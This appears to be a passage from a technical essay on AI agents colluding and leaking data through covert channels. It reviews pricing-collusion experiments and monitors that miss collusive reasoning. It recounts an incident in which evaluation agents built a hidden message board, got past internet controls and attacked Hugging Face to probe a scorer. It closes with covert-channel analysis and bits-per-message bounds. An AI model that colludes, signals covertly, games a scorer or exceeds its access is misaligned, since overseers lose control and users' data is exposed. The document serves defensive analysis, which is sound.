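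*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment in which other agents divided a market between them. The agents, built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, ran two firms that sold the same two goods, and each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each agent withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, which left each with a market of its own. The outcome resembles the one that the spectrum bidders needed signals to reach, but it is weaker evidence of collusion than the pricing experiments because the cost differences alone would justify some specialisation.

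Newer studies examine when the effect breaks down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents (ones that give weight to future profits) kept prices above the competitive level, and making the agents different weakened this. The same pattern appeared with a more recent commercial model. Differences in model size alone did not help and could strengthen collusion, with the larger model settling on a high price and the smaller one following it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also reports evidence that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion, so regulators should not depend on variety among suppliers.

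Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, had a stronger effect. Prices fell to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to the cost of producing one more unit and below the static Nash equilibrium, the price at which no firm could gain by changing its own price alone. The agents overcorrected, competing harder than self-interested firms would. Older pricing algorithms, which learn by trial and error, cannot take such an instruction. However, the firm that runs a pricing agent writes its instructions and profits from high prices. Unlike in the booking example, collusion here harms customers but may benefit the agent's own user.

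Monitors cannot reliably detect collusion by reading the agents' reasoning. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three firms. They measured separately whether a model's written reasoning honestly stated its aim and whether it accurately described how the model set its price. The most collusive model openly reported that it meant to cooperate but misdescribed how it set prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately still kept prices above the Nash level in both kinds of market. A monitor that looks for dishonest or inconsistent reasoning could therefore pass an agent that keeps prices high.

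All these results come from simulated markets, which are simpler than real ones. Real sellers face changing costs, new competitors and customers who may not notice a price. The experiments show that current kinds of agents can reach collusive prices without a message channel, but not how often this happens in real markets.

### How agents coordinate without a channel

Economists have long been able to explain how sellers can collude without communicating. Suppose two travel agents sell rooms in the same city. Each earns $1,000 a day if both charge a high price, and $600 if both charge the competitive price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,600 on the first day, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $600 a day from then on.

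Undercutting therefore gains $600 once and loses $400 on every later day. Whether it pays depends on how much the travel agent cares about the future. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow, between 0 and 1. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting when

$$\frac{1000}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 1600 + \frac{600\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta \geq 0.6$. Two sufficiently patient sellers can keep prices high indefinitely, with no agreement and no message, provided that each can see the other's price and expects a cut to be answered with a cut. This fits both the finding that patient agents sustained high prices and the agents' written concern about price wars.

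The sellers here exchange only their prices, which have to be public so that customers can buy. No price has a hidden meaning. If a designer removed the free-text fields, fixed the order of items and scheduled every message for a set time, the two sellers could still watch each other's prices and respond. Rounding every price to the nearest ten dollars would leave very little room for a code, but it would not hide a large price cut.

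Shared training is another route, and it may need even less information. Two companies may use the same model, or models trained on much the same text. Given similar instructions and facts, such agents are likely to reason alike. Each might conclude that undercutting would start a price war and that a sensible competitor would see this too. Both might then post a high price on the first day, before either has seen the other act. No information passes between them, because what they have in common predates the task.

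The same could happen among the booking assistants that are supposed to compete for cheap dates on behalf of different travellers. Identical assistants would at first tend to pick the same date, so to divide the dates up they need some difference between them that they can all see. A public fact can supply it, as the difference in production costs may have done in the two-good experiment. For instance, if every assistant could see the list of travellers, they might all infer the same division from its order.

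Finding channels and bounding their capacity can show that a medical file would take months to leak through a booking form, but it can't rule out this kind of collusion, because the agents use only what they must be allowed to see or already have in common. Preventing it requires measures aimed at behaviour and outcomes, such as instructing agents not to collude or comparing the resulting prices with competitive ones.

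### The July 2026 message board

In the pricing experiments, researchers gave agents a market and watched what they did. In July 2026, OpenAI found agents communicating in an evaluation where it had meant each of them to work alone. The evaluation was ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were instructed to solve their own tasks. They had not been told to cooperate or given the tools that OpenAI provides to agents meant to work in groups.

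The agents did share one service, which they needed to install software packages, and they began leaving each other messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, took part between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. The agents also got past the controls on internet access, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

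METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The figures are therefore approximate, but the investigators also had a copy of the message board.

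Many of the agents had a task that could not be solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for help. They also wanted to trick the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, and most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed.

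The communication had started earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents built this first board with access it had given them for installing packages, without exploiting any vulnerability. OpenAI believes that the habit came from training other agents to work in teams, and that it then carried over to agents without team tools. Often an agent saved a note for its own use, and another agent found it and realised that the service could carry messages. Severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common as one training run progressed.

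OpenAI had several chances to recognise what was happening:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
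- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' heavy activity made the service fail. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator access, took the service offline and later rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new board in the rebuilt service.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual use of credentials led to the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. The next day, OpenAI connected it to the break-in at Hugging Face.

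The board was thus visible to some staff almost two months before OpenAI understood its importance. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or realise the communication's significance. The sequence suggests that the nature of the alerts also contributed to the delay. They detected network scanning, an outage and misused credentials, which are the usual signs of a break-in, and staff repaired the kind of damage a break-in causes. Communication between isolated agents triggered none of the alerts that OpenAI describes. Once the service was working again and its known weaknesses were blocked, the evaluations could restart, but the agents still had the same motive to communicate and another place to do it.

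The board was a storage channel, but the agents made little effort to hide what they wrote on it, and many messages were in abbreviated but readable English. The board also had room for far more information than a booking form. The incident is therefore poor evidence that agents would conceal data in a choice of room types. It is much better evidence about their motive to communicate, because they sought each other out without being asked.

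It also bears on whether agents can develop a shared convention without help. The agents on the board worked out a structured way to sort messages, address them to particular agents and resolve conflicts. They adopted words such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work. They had an advantage over strangers, since many ran on the same model and all could explain a new rule in plain language. Agents limited to three booking fields would find it harder to develop a convention. Such messages also turned up outside the package service. Self-identified OpenAI agents posted 18,000 messages on a public German wiki over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

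In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new containment tests in which researchers asked isolated agents to communicate, and the agents did so through shared hardware. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) that the agents' task was to exchange preset test messages, and that in most tests the agents were given the kind of channel to use or the code. The tests therefore measure what agents can do with a shared machine when instructed, not how often they would try it unprompted.

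## Finding the channels in a protocol

Calculating how much an agent might leak requires a list of the ways it could do so. The list has to include things that nobody regards as part of the protocol, such as the package service that hosted the July 2026 message board. Evaluators of secure operating systems faced the same task and at first had few systematic ways to approach it. Researchers then developed methods such as the shared resource matrix, covert flow trees and noninterference. All of them start from a description of what the system does. Language models have no such description, so the methods need some changes to suit agents.

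### The shared resource matrix

The matrix is a table that an analyst fills in by hand or with software. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, Kemmerer (1983) gave each attribute of a shared resource a row and each operation of the system a column. A shared resource is anything that more than one process (a running program) can read or change. Kemmerer listed attributes separately because two processes may see different aspects of the same resource. For example, one might learn only whether a file is locked, and another only its size.

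His example is a small system in which a process must lock a file before writing to it and open it before reading it. No process can lock a file that another has open. For each operation, the analyst marks R beside every attribute the operation reads and M beside every attribute it modifies. An operation that checks an attribute only to decide whether to go ahead still reads it. Locking a file therefore counts as reading the list of processes that have the file open, because the attempt fails unless that list is empty. This is part of the resulting matrix:

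| Attribute of a file | Lock the file | Open the file | Ask whether it is locked | Ask whether it is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is locked | R, M | R | R | |
| Which processes have it open | R | R, M | | R |

The analyst next adds indirect reads. For example, if logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, an operation that displays this list may depend on the file's contents even though it never reads the file directly. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file in the display operation's column. Repeating this until no new entries appear produces what Kemmerer called the transitive closure of the matrix.

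The analyst can then discard every row that lacks either an R or an M. Each remaining attribute is a candidate, and it can serve as a storage channel only if it meets four conditions:

1. The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
2. The sender can make the attribute change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. Some mechanism lets the two start communicating and keep events in the right order.

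A timing channel also requires a shared attribute and a way to keep events in order. Both parties also need a time reference, such as a clock, and the sender must be able to alter how long the receiver takes to detect a change.

The matrix helps with the first three conditions for a storage channel. For the fourth, the analyst has to think of a workable scenario, which Kemmerer wrote "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed". The analyst reaches one of four conclusions about each candidate: the two processes already have a legal way to communicate, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same process, or a potential channel exists.

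In the example system, five attributes had both an R and an M. Kemmerer judged two of them, whether a file is locked and which processes have it open, to be potential channels. A process that may only write to a file can learn something about a process that may only read it, because an open file cannot be locked.

Kemmerer then added an operation that lets a process give up the processor early, which made the identity of the running process an attribute that processes could change. This attribute is useless as a storage channel, because any process that checks it finds only that it is itself the one running. But a process with a clock can measure how long it waited for its turn, so the attribute can serve as a timing channel. An analyst therefore has to test each row for both kinds of channel.

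### Covert flow trees

The matrix shows which attributes can carry information but not which sequence of operations would transmit it. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) introduced a tree diagram that an analyst can search for such sequences. The top of the tree is the goal of passing information through a particular attribute. To achieve it, an operation has to modify the attribute and the receiver has to recognise the modification, and each of these requirements has its own branch below the goal.

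The receiver can recognise an attribute's value directly, through an operation that returns it, or indirectly, through an operation that reads the attribute and changes something else, which the receiver must then recognise. The analyst extends every branch until it reaches an operation or a dead end.

UC Davis' *Lecture 21, May 18, 2026* (2026), from a computer security course, includes a worked example about file locks. Two operations, locking and unlocking, change the lock. A receiver can detect the change by asking directly whether the file is locked, or by trying to open the file and then asking whether anyone has it open. Two ways to change the lock and two ways to detect the change give four paths. Removing the direct question would still leave the indirect route.

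The tree can also include paths that don't work. In the lecture's program, a process that asks whether a file is open gets a random answer if it doesn't have permission to read the file. The tree records which attributes each operation uses but not conditions like this one, so someone has to check every path against the permissions. The search can also miss channels. Some branches loop, and the analyst limits the number of repetitions, which excludes any route that needs more. Kemmerer and Porras designed the trees for storage channels, and any resource missing from the analyst's list will also be missing from the tree.

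### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead started by specifying which users must not affect which others, and then set out to prove that the system complied. A group of users $G$ does not interfere with a group $G'$ if nothing $G$ does changes what $G'$ sees.

To make this exact, let $w$ be any sequence of commands, each issued by a particular user, and let $[\![w]\!]_u$ be the output that user $u$ sees after the system has carried out $w$ from its initial state. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from $G$ deleted. Then $G$ does not interfere with $G'$ if

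$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![p_G(w)]\!]_u$$

for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$.

For the booking protocol, $G$ could be whoever enters private data into the assistant's records, and $G'$ could contain only the travel agent. The condition holds only if, for every history of entries and booking requests, the travel agent sees exactly the same messages when the system is run again without the private entries. If deleting the medical file changes a single star rating, the condition fails, whether the assistant was signalling or choosing a more comfortable hotel for a patient.

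Because nobody can test every possible history, analysts group the system's internal states that look the same to a given user. They then try to prove that running the same command in any two states from a group leads to states that still look the same to that user, and that commands from users with higher clearance never change what that user sees.

Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, a computer meant to hold data at several levels of secrecy. The UC Davis lecture reproduces a step where the noninterference proof fails. Two states are identical except that one contains a secret file, so they should look the same to a user with low clearance, who cannot see the file. But if that user tries to create a file with the same name, the attempt fails in the state with the secret file and succeeds in the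 other, so the failed proof reveals a covert channel. According to UC Davis, the matrix analysis found two channels, one through an object's assigned secrecy level and the other through its assigned type.

As with the secret file, a refusal can depend on something that the person refused is not allowed to know. Error messages that deny access to an object are therefore a source of information, as Millen (1987) observed.

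Noninterference covers only what the formal model includes. Goguen and Meseguer did not try to model information that users obtain outside the system, or what they can infer by combining facts they are allowed to have. Timing channels are much harder to cover than storage channels, because the model would have to treat the order of events as a property of the objects. Noninterference is also a yes-or-no condition, so a system that leaks one bit a year fails in the same way as one that leaks everything. Gligor's guide therefore recommended the method more for proving that trusted programs are isolated than for analysing an operating system's kernel, or core, where many variables are shared.

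### What the searches found and missed

Kemmerer and colleagues used the matrix on the design of a secure network front end, a computer that handles communications for another machine. Kemmerer did not list the channels because the design was proprietary, but he reported that the fastest could carry 5,000 bits per second in the worst case and that 20 bits per second was typical. The designers then blocked the channels or reduced their capacity. The method was useful on a real product, although readers cannot tell from the published account how many channels it missed.

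For Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system, analysts built a matrix for three internal variables from the reference manuals, and a software tool analysed the source code for the same variables. Gligor reports that the analysts missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another, mostly because the manuals lacked detail. Some channels do not exist until a system is built. In Kemmerer's example, the English description sets no limit on the list of processes that have a file open, but a real list may fill up, and other processes can detect when it does.

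Analyzing source code produces false alarms instead. In Unix, reading a file and writing to one use the same internal function. An analyst who examines only that function will find flows that occur only during writing and may attribute them to reading as well. Goguen and Meseguer complained that methods based on potential flows leave analysts with many cases that cannot occur. A long list of candidates is still safer than a short one if analysts have time to check it.

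### Adapting the search to agents

No manual or source code specifies what a language model will write. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) points out that agents decide what to include in their messages through learned behaviour, not explicit programming. An analyst can read the code that runs the model, but that code does not show which hotel the model will choose or why.

When a formal specification left the result of an operation open under certain circumstances, Kemmerer had the analyst assume the worst, that the result might depend on any part of the system's state, and put an R in every row of that operation's column. An analysis of agents should likewise assume that an agent's output can depend on everything the agent has read, and that the agent can make any choice the protocol permits. The M therefore stays in the row for request order even if the assistant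 is instructed not to vary the order of its requests. It can be removed if a program sorts the requests.

This assumption removes the need to trace indirect reads inside the model, since every output already counts as depending on every input. Indirect reads between the parts of the system still matter. Suppose the assistant saves its user's treatment dates in a memory that an assistant at the user's workplace can also read. Both assistants book through the same travel agent. The travel agent can't read the memory, but it may still learn about the treatment from the workplace assistant's bookings.

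An analyst should dismiss a covert channel only if the policy already lets the same information through. The travel agent would gain nothing by inferring the arrival date from the time of a request, for example, because it can read the date in the booking form. Kemmerer's broader rule about legal channels dismisses a covert channel if the two processes can already communicate openly. This works in an operating system because a process with permission to write to a file can write anything there. But a booking form accepts only certain content, and Kemmerer's rule would dismiss every channel between the assistant and the travel agent because the assistant may send bookings.

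Kemmerer's method also assumes a single processor that runs one process at a time, whereas agents run simultaneously on many machines. Secure operating systems rank their users by clearance, and evaluators look for information flowing from a higher level to a lower one. The assistant and the travel agent have no such ranking, and colluding agents may need to communicate in both directions, so the analyst has to examine the travel agent's replies too.

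An analysis that assumes an agent might make any permitted choice will flag many channels that no agent ever uses. But it remains valid when a supplier replaces the model, as long as the protocol, tools and machines stay the same.

### A matrix for the booking protocol

The matrix below has a column for each party that handles a booking request, rather than for each operation. M means that the party can change the attribute, and R means that it can observe it. The entries for the shared resources assume that the travel agent has access to them.

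| Attribute | Assistant | Checking program | Travel agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field values | M | R | R | Potential storage channel |
| Optional fields, filled in or blank | M | R | R | None while all three fields are required; otherwise a potential storage channel |
| Order of items | M | R | R | Potential storage channel if the assistant sends several bookings and no program sorts them |
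| Number of messages | M | R | R | Potential storage channel |
| Send time | M | R, M | R | Potential timing channel |
| Refusals and errors | M | R, M | R, if reported | Potential storage channel if the travel agent learns of them |
| Shared memory | R, M | | R, M | Potential storage channel |
| Shared tools | R, M | | R, M | Potential storage or timing channel |
| Shared servers | R, M | R, M | R, M | Potential timing channel |

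Kemmerer's fourth condition, a way to start events and keep them in order, rarely rules out a channel here because the assistant and the travel agent already take turns as part of their work.

The checking program, as described so far, controls only the field values. It tests each message separately, so three valid bookings pass even if the user needed only one. It has no rule about when an agent may send a message, and checking each message adds a small delay.

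Whether the assistant can signal through refusals depends on who is notified of them, which a protocol's documentation may not mention. If the program notifies the travel agent when it rejects a request, the assistant can trigger that notice by submitting an invalid value. The travel agent sees at most a gap if the program reports rejections only to the user. The travel agent can also send refusals of its own. A reply that no suites are available is a normal part of booking, and neither the assistant nor the program can easily check whether it is true.

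The last three rows lie outside the booking form. The two agents might, for example, use the same hotel search service or rent computing capacity from the same provider. The principle, as stated in a recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, is that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". Someone who knows how the agents are installed has to fill in these rows, because the protocol specification will not list the machines and services the agents share.

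The travel agent's replies need their own matrix, which would have the same rows but with the roles reversed and fields such as the price.

### The seven channels of AgentLeak

El Yagoubi and colleagues compiled a different list for their benchmark, AgentLeak. The list has seven channels through which private data can spread among cooperating agents: the final output to the user, messages between agents, the inputs sent to tools, the results that tools return, shared memory, logs, and files or other stored records.

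The benchmark searches these places for private content using exact matching, pattern matching and a judge model. It has counterparts to the field values, shared memory and shared tools in the booking matrix, but not to the order of items, the number of messages, the send time or the load on shared servers, because private content does not appear in those. The comparison also shows that the booking matrix has no row for logs or files. It would need one if the assistant saved an itinerary where the travel company could open it.

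The benchmark contains 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured three of the seven channels on a large scale, in 4,979 runs with five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When several agents worked together, private data appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7%, and in the final output in 27.2%. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent's appointment confirmation leaked no private data, but the agent had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

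In 68.9% of runs, data leaked through at least one of the three channels. An audit of the final output alone would have missed the leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about three fifths of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues call the 41.7% a share of violations, but it is the difference between two shares of runs. The benchmark counts any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even between agents that belong to the same organisation, so the figures measure how freely agents pass data to one another, not how often it reaches an outsider.

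### How the arrangement of agents affects leakage

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, used the same seven channels to study whether the agents' arrangement changes who receives private data. They selected 485 AgentLeak scenarios that involved real coordination between agents and tracked one private fact in each. They ran every scenario in six arrangements, or topologies. These included a star, in which one coordinator assigns work to the others; a peer-to-peer network, in which every agent can message every other; and a hierarchy, in which instructions pass through intermediate coordinators. The main tests used the model Qwen3-32B and LangGraph, a software framework for coordinating agents.

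The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure hardly varied, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. The share in which the fact reached an agent that the larger arrangement had added varied much more. These are the results without an attacker:

| Arrangement | Number of agents | Fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0% |
| Star | 7 | 35.3% |
| Peer-to-peer | 4 | 45.6% |
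| Peer-to-peer | 7 | 44.1% |
| Peer-to-peer | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

With an attacker, the figure for the hierarchy rose to as much as 52.2%. The 0% for two agents is true by definition, since that arrangement has no added agents. The comparison between the three arrangements of seven agents and the lack of any clear increase from four agents to ten are more informative. The fact reached some unauthorised recipient in 84.3% to 86.0% of scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of about 62% for unauthorised disclosures of any kind.

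The ranking of arrangements did not hold for other systems. Across the larger arrangements, the fact reached an added agent in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini but in 9.3% to 11.5% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. In a separate comparison of eight frameworks using the same model and scenarios, leakage ranged from 0.29% to 43.38%. It is therefore hard to predict how much agents will leak from a diagram of which ones may talk to each other.

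A shared record of the work may explain part of the difference between frameworks. In the hierarchy, some added agents could receive the fact only if another agent relayed it. With AutoGen, in which agents pass messages along, the rate was 34.0% when an added agent was directly reachable and 2.8% when all of them needed a relay. With LangGraph, which keeps a shared record, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider the shared record a likely but unproven reason. The pattern fits the matrix's rule for indirect reads, under which an agent that can read a shared record counts as having access to whatever influenced that record.

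The researchers also built a filter that decides whether to disguise or remove a private value according to who is about to receive it. It reduced the share of protected values that reached unauthorised recipients from 96.7% to 29.25%. Deleting every detected value reduced the share to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the filter. The figures for permitted disclosures come from only ten scenarios, the ones in which the policy permitted any. The detector had missed 95.5% of the values that still got through. Among values with a recognisable format, such as account numbers, an early version of the detector found 85.3% of those in messages between agents but only 39.2% of those in the structured inputs to tools. Content scanners may therefore be less effective on a restricted protocol than on prose.

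One experiment in the study comes close to a practical test of noninterference. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran each scenario twice, changing only the private fact. For 244 pairs in which neither run disclosed the fact, they recorded 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as the number of tool calls. They tested whether a statistical model could use these features to tell the two runs apart. Guessing would be right half the time, and the model was right 50.2% of the time after one turn, 56.6% after five and 50.0% after twenty.

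The result after five turns could have indicated a covert or side channel. However, the researchers had always generated the same member of each pair first, so they could not separate the effect of the private fact from that of the order, and they did not count the result as leakage. Randomising the order or repeating each run several times would remove this problem. The agents in these tests had no reason to signal, and the study's main threat model excluded both collusion and channels beyond the seven. An agent trying to signal could have used a feature that nobody recorded.

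## Bounding what values and ordering can carry

The matrix for the booking protocol shows that the assistant might signal through field values, the order of requests or the number of messages, but not how much information each could carry. An analyst can calculate an upper limit by counting the sender's options. The limit holds for any code the two agents might share, so the analyst doesn't need to find out whether they have one.

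### Counting the possible messages

Suppose the assistant can choose among $M$ messages that would all serve the task equally well. However it chooses, the travel agent receives one of $M$ possible messages and can draw at most $M$ different conclusions. To express this in bits, let $S$ be the secret data and $C$ the message. The mutual information $I(S;C)$ is the average amount by which seeing the message reduces uncertainty about the secret. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, apply a standard inequality to messages between AI agents:

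$$I(S;C) \leq H(C) \leq \log_2 M$$

A message cannot reveal more about the secret than its own entropy, $H(C)$. A key the agents agreed on in advance does not raise this limit, provided the key does not depend on the user's data.

The travel agent cannot get around the limit by analysing the booking or passing it on. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, explains that this follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a message can never increase what it reveals about its source. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running groups of agents, applies the inequality to a pair of them. One agent can read a private project but has no network access. It sends questions to a researcher agent that can search the web but cannot see the project. If everything the first agent sends has a fixed total length of $k$ bytes, at most $8k$ bits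 about the project can get out, however many websites the researcher visits. This bound holds only if the length is fixed, because a variable length would also carry information, and if the two agents have no other route between them.

For the booking protocol, the three fields can carry $\log_2 3 + \log_2 5 + \log_2 30$ bits, or about 8.8 bits per message. The user's request reduces this:

| What the request fixes | Possible messages | Upper limit in bits |
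|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 5 × 30 = 450 | 8.81 |
| The room type | 1 × 5 × 30 = 150 | 7.23 |
| At least four stars, and one of seven dates | 3 × 2 × 7 = 42 | 5.39 |
| The room type and the date | 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 | 2.32 |
| All three fields | 1 | 0 |

Sometimes a request rules out combinations instead of single values. If the user's budget excludes suites in four-star and five-star hotels, two of the 15 combinations of room and rating disappear, which leaves 390 messages and 8.61 bits. Adding up the limits for the separate fields would give 8.81 bits, which is a valid upper bound but slightly too high.

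The lower rows of the table apply only if a program blocks messages that contradict the user's request. The program described so far checks messages only against the protocol, and by the time the user notices a wrong booking, the travel agent has already received the message. Unless the program also enforces the request, the safe limit remains 8.81 bits.

### Order, precision and silence

A sender can arrange $n$ distinct items in $n!$ orders, where $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \cdots \times 1$, so their order can carry up to $\log_2 n!$ bits. Five items allow 120 orders, or 6.9 bits. Ten items allow about 3.6 million, or 21.8 bits, which exceeds the capacity of two complete bookings. If a program always sorts the items the same way, their order carries no information.

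An analyst can easily count order twice. If the assistant sends five bookings one after another and can choose every field, the messages can carry 44.1 bits in total, which already includes the information in their order. Sorting them would reduce this to about 37.2 bits. The analyst should add $\log_2 n!$ only when the task determines which items the assistant sends but leaves their order open.

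The travel agent's replies need the same treatment, especially where they contain precise numbers. If the agent quotes a nightly price to the cent between $100.00 and $299.99, there are 20,000 possible prices, so one quotation can carry up to 14.3 bits, far more than the booking request it answers. Ten-dollar bands would reduce this to 20 possibilities, or 4.3 bits, and three bands would reduce it to 1.6 bits. If the price follows from a published tariff and a program checks it, the price carries no information beyond the room type, rating and date.

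Many users could not check a price that closely. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a version of Lampson's example in which the customer cannot compute the bill and can judge only whether it is roughly plausible. Such a customer can bound the leak only by multiplying the capacity of each bill by the number of bills. For example, a traveller who would accept any price within $20 of the usual one leaves the travel agent 4,001 prices in whole cents to choose from, or about 12 bits.

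Silence also counts as a message. It raises the number of possibilities in the booking protocol from 450 to 451, which hardly changes the limit. But if the request fixes every field, the assistant's only remaining choice is whether to book, which can carry one bit. An optional field has one more possible value than its list contains, because the sender can leave it blank. If all three fields were optional, the assistant could send 4 × 6 × 31 = 744 different messages, which can carry 9.5 bits.

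Metere treats refusals in the same way. If a program lets an agent request any of $|D|$ kinds of action and rejects everything else, each request can carry at most $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits. Repeated refusals add more. If the checking program notifies the travel agent of every rejection and lets the assistant fail up to four times before a valid booking, there are 5 × 450 = 2,250 possible outcomes, or 11.1 bits. If the program allows unlimited attempts, there is no upper limit on the information that the number of rejections can carry.

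### Adding up a conversation

Agents usually exchange several messages and can adapt each one to what came before. Let $C_1, \ldots, C_T$ be the assistant's messages, $R_1, \ldots, R_T$ the travel agent's replies, and $X_t$ everything that either side sent before message $t$. The chain rule of mutual information divides what the whole conversation reveals into what each step adds:

$$I(S; C_1, R_1, \ldots, C_T, R_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(S; C_t \mid X_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(S; R_t \mid X_t, C_t)$$

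The second sum is zero if the travel agent has no other source of information about the secret, because its replies then add nothing to the messages it has already received. In the first sum, each term is at most the logarithm of $M_t$, the number of messages open to the assistant at that step. Therefore

$$I(S; C_1, R_1, \ldots, C_T, R_T) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 M_t$$

Ten bookings can carry at most about 88 bits, whether the agents follow a fixed plan or change it after every reply. Tailor proves that limits on each turn add up to a limit on the conversation, even when colluding agents adapt. The analyst has to count every message that reaches the same recipient, even if it belongs to a different task.

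*Trident* (2026) describes a working agent system that keeps such a total while it runs. As in CaMeL, one language model plans the task and a second reads the untrusted text, and here the second may also answer the planner's questions, but only in fixed forms. A program counts each answer against a budget of bits. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among $n$ candidates counts as $\log_2(n+1)$ bits because "none" is also a possible answer. The program also counts list lengths, optional fields and ordering unless the form fixes them or the planner cannot see them. The number of bits counted for a question does not depend on its answer, so the count itself reveals nothing about the answer.

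The system meters information in the opposite direction from the booking problem, to limit how far a hostile email can steer the agent. Its designers leave the metering of private data to future work, but the arithmetic is the same. They prove their limit by drawing all possible conversations as a tree, with a branch for each possible answer. Where an answer counts as $c$ bits, the tree splits into at most $2^c$ branches, so a total limit of $B$ bits allows at most $2^B$ different conversations. They also checked the proof by computer.

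In tests on tasks that depended on untrusted content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and another 5 to 10 for reports of success or failure, so even narrow questions add up within a single task. The designers estimated that capping each budget at 32 bits would reduce the share of tasks completed under attack with GPT-4.1 from 54.2% to 49.0%.

The sum may be much higher than the actual leak. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two yes-or-no tests of a secret number. Ten tests of whether the secret is larger than a chosen number can distinguish 1,024 cases, or the full 10 bits, but ten tests of whether it equals a particular guess can distinguish only 11, or about 3.5 bits.

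*L3M* proposes a second limit, which the system does not yet enforce: an agent cannot leak more private data than it has read. If it has read 64 bytes of private data and sends two requests of 50 bytes each, it has leaked at most 64 bytes, not 100. An assistant that can see only one private fact therefore has little to leak, however many bookings it makes.

Limits based on how often each message normally occurs cannot be added across rounds the way limits from counting possible messages can. Pandey and colleagues consider a sender with two possible messages, one of which makes up two thirds of normal traffic, and a private fact that is equally likely to be true or false. A sender that keeps exactly to the normal proportions can reveal at most 0.459 bits in one round. Over two rounds, with a new fact each time, it can reveal 1.099 bits, more than twice the one-round limit. If it knows both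 facts from the start, it can reveal 1.394 bits. Counting the possible messages gives a limit of one bit per round, or two bits over two rounds, which holds in all of these cases.

### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

Mutual information is an average, so a low figure can hide a serious leak that happens only some of the time. Smith demonstrates this with two programs that each process a 64-bit secret whose possible values are all equally likely. The first program publishes the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes only the number 1. The second always publishes the secret's last nine bits.

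An observer of the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second still faces $2^{55}$ equally likely possibilities. Yet the first looks slightly safer by mutual information, because it leaks 8.17 bits and the second leaks 9.

Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much a message improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Let $V(S)$ be the probability of the most likely secret, and $V(S \mid C)$ the average chance of a correct guess by someone who has seen the message. The leakage is

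$$\log_2 \frac{V(S \mid C)}{V(S)}$$

By this measure, the first program leaks about 61 of the 64 bits, while the second still leaks 9.

The limit from counting messages also covers min-entropy leakage. Smith's formula for the chance of a correct guess leads to it directly:

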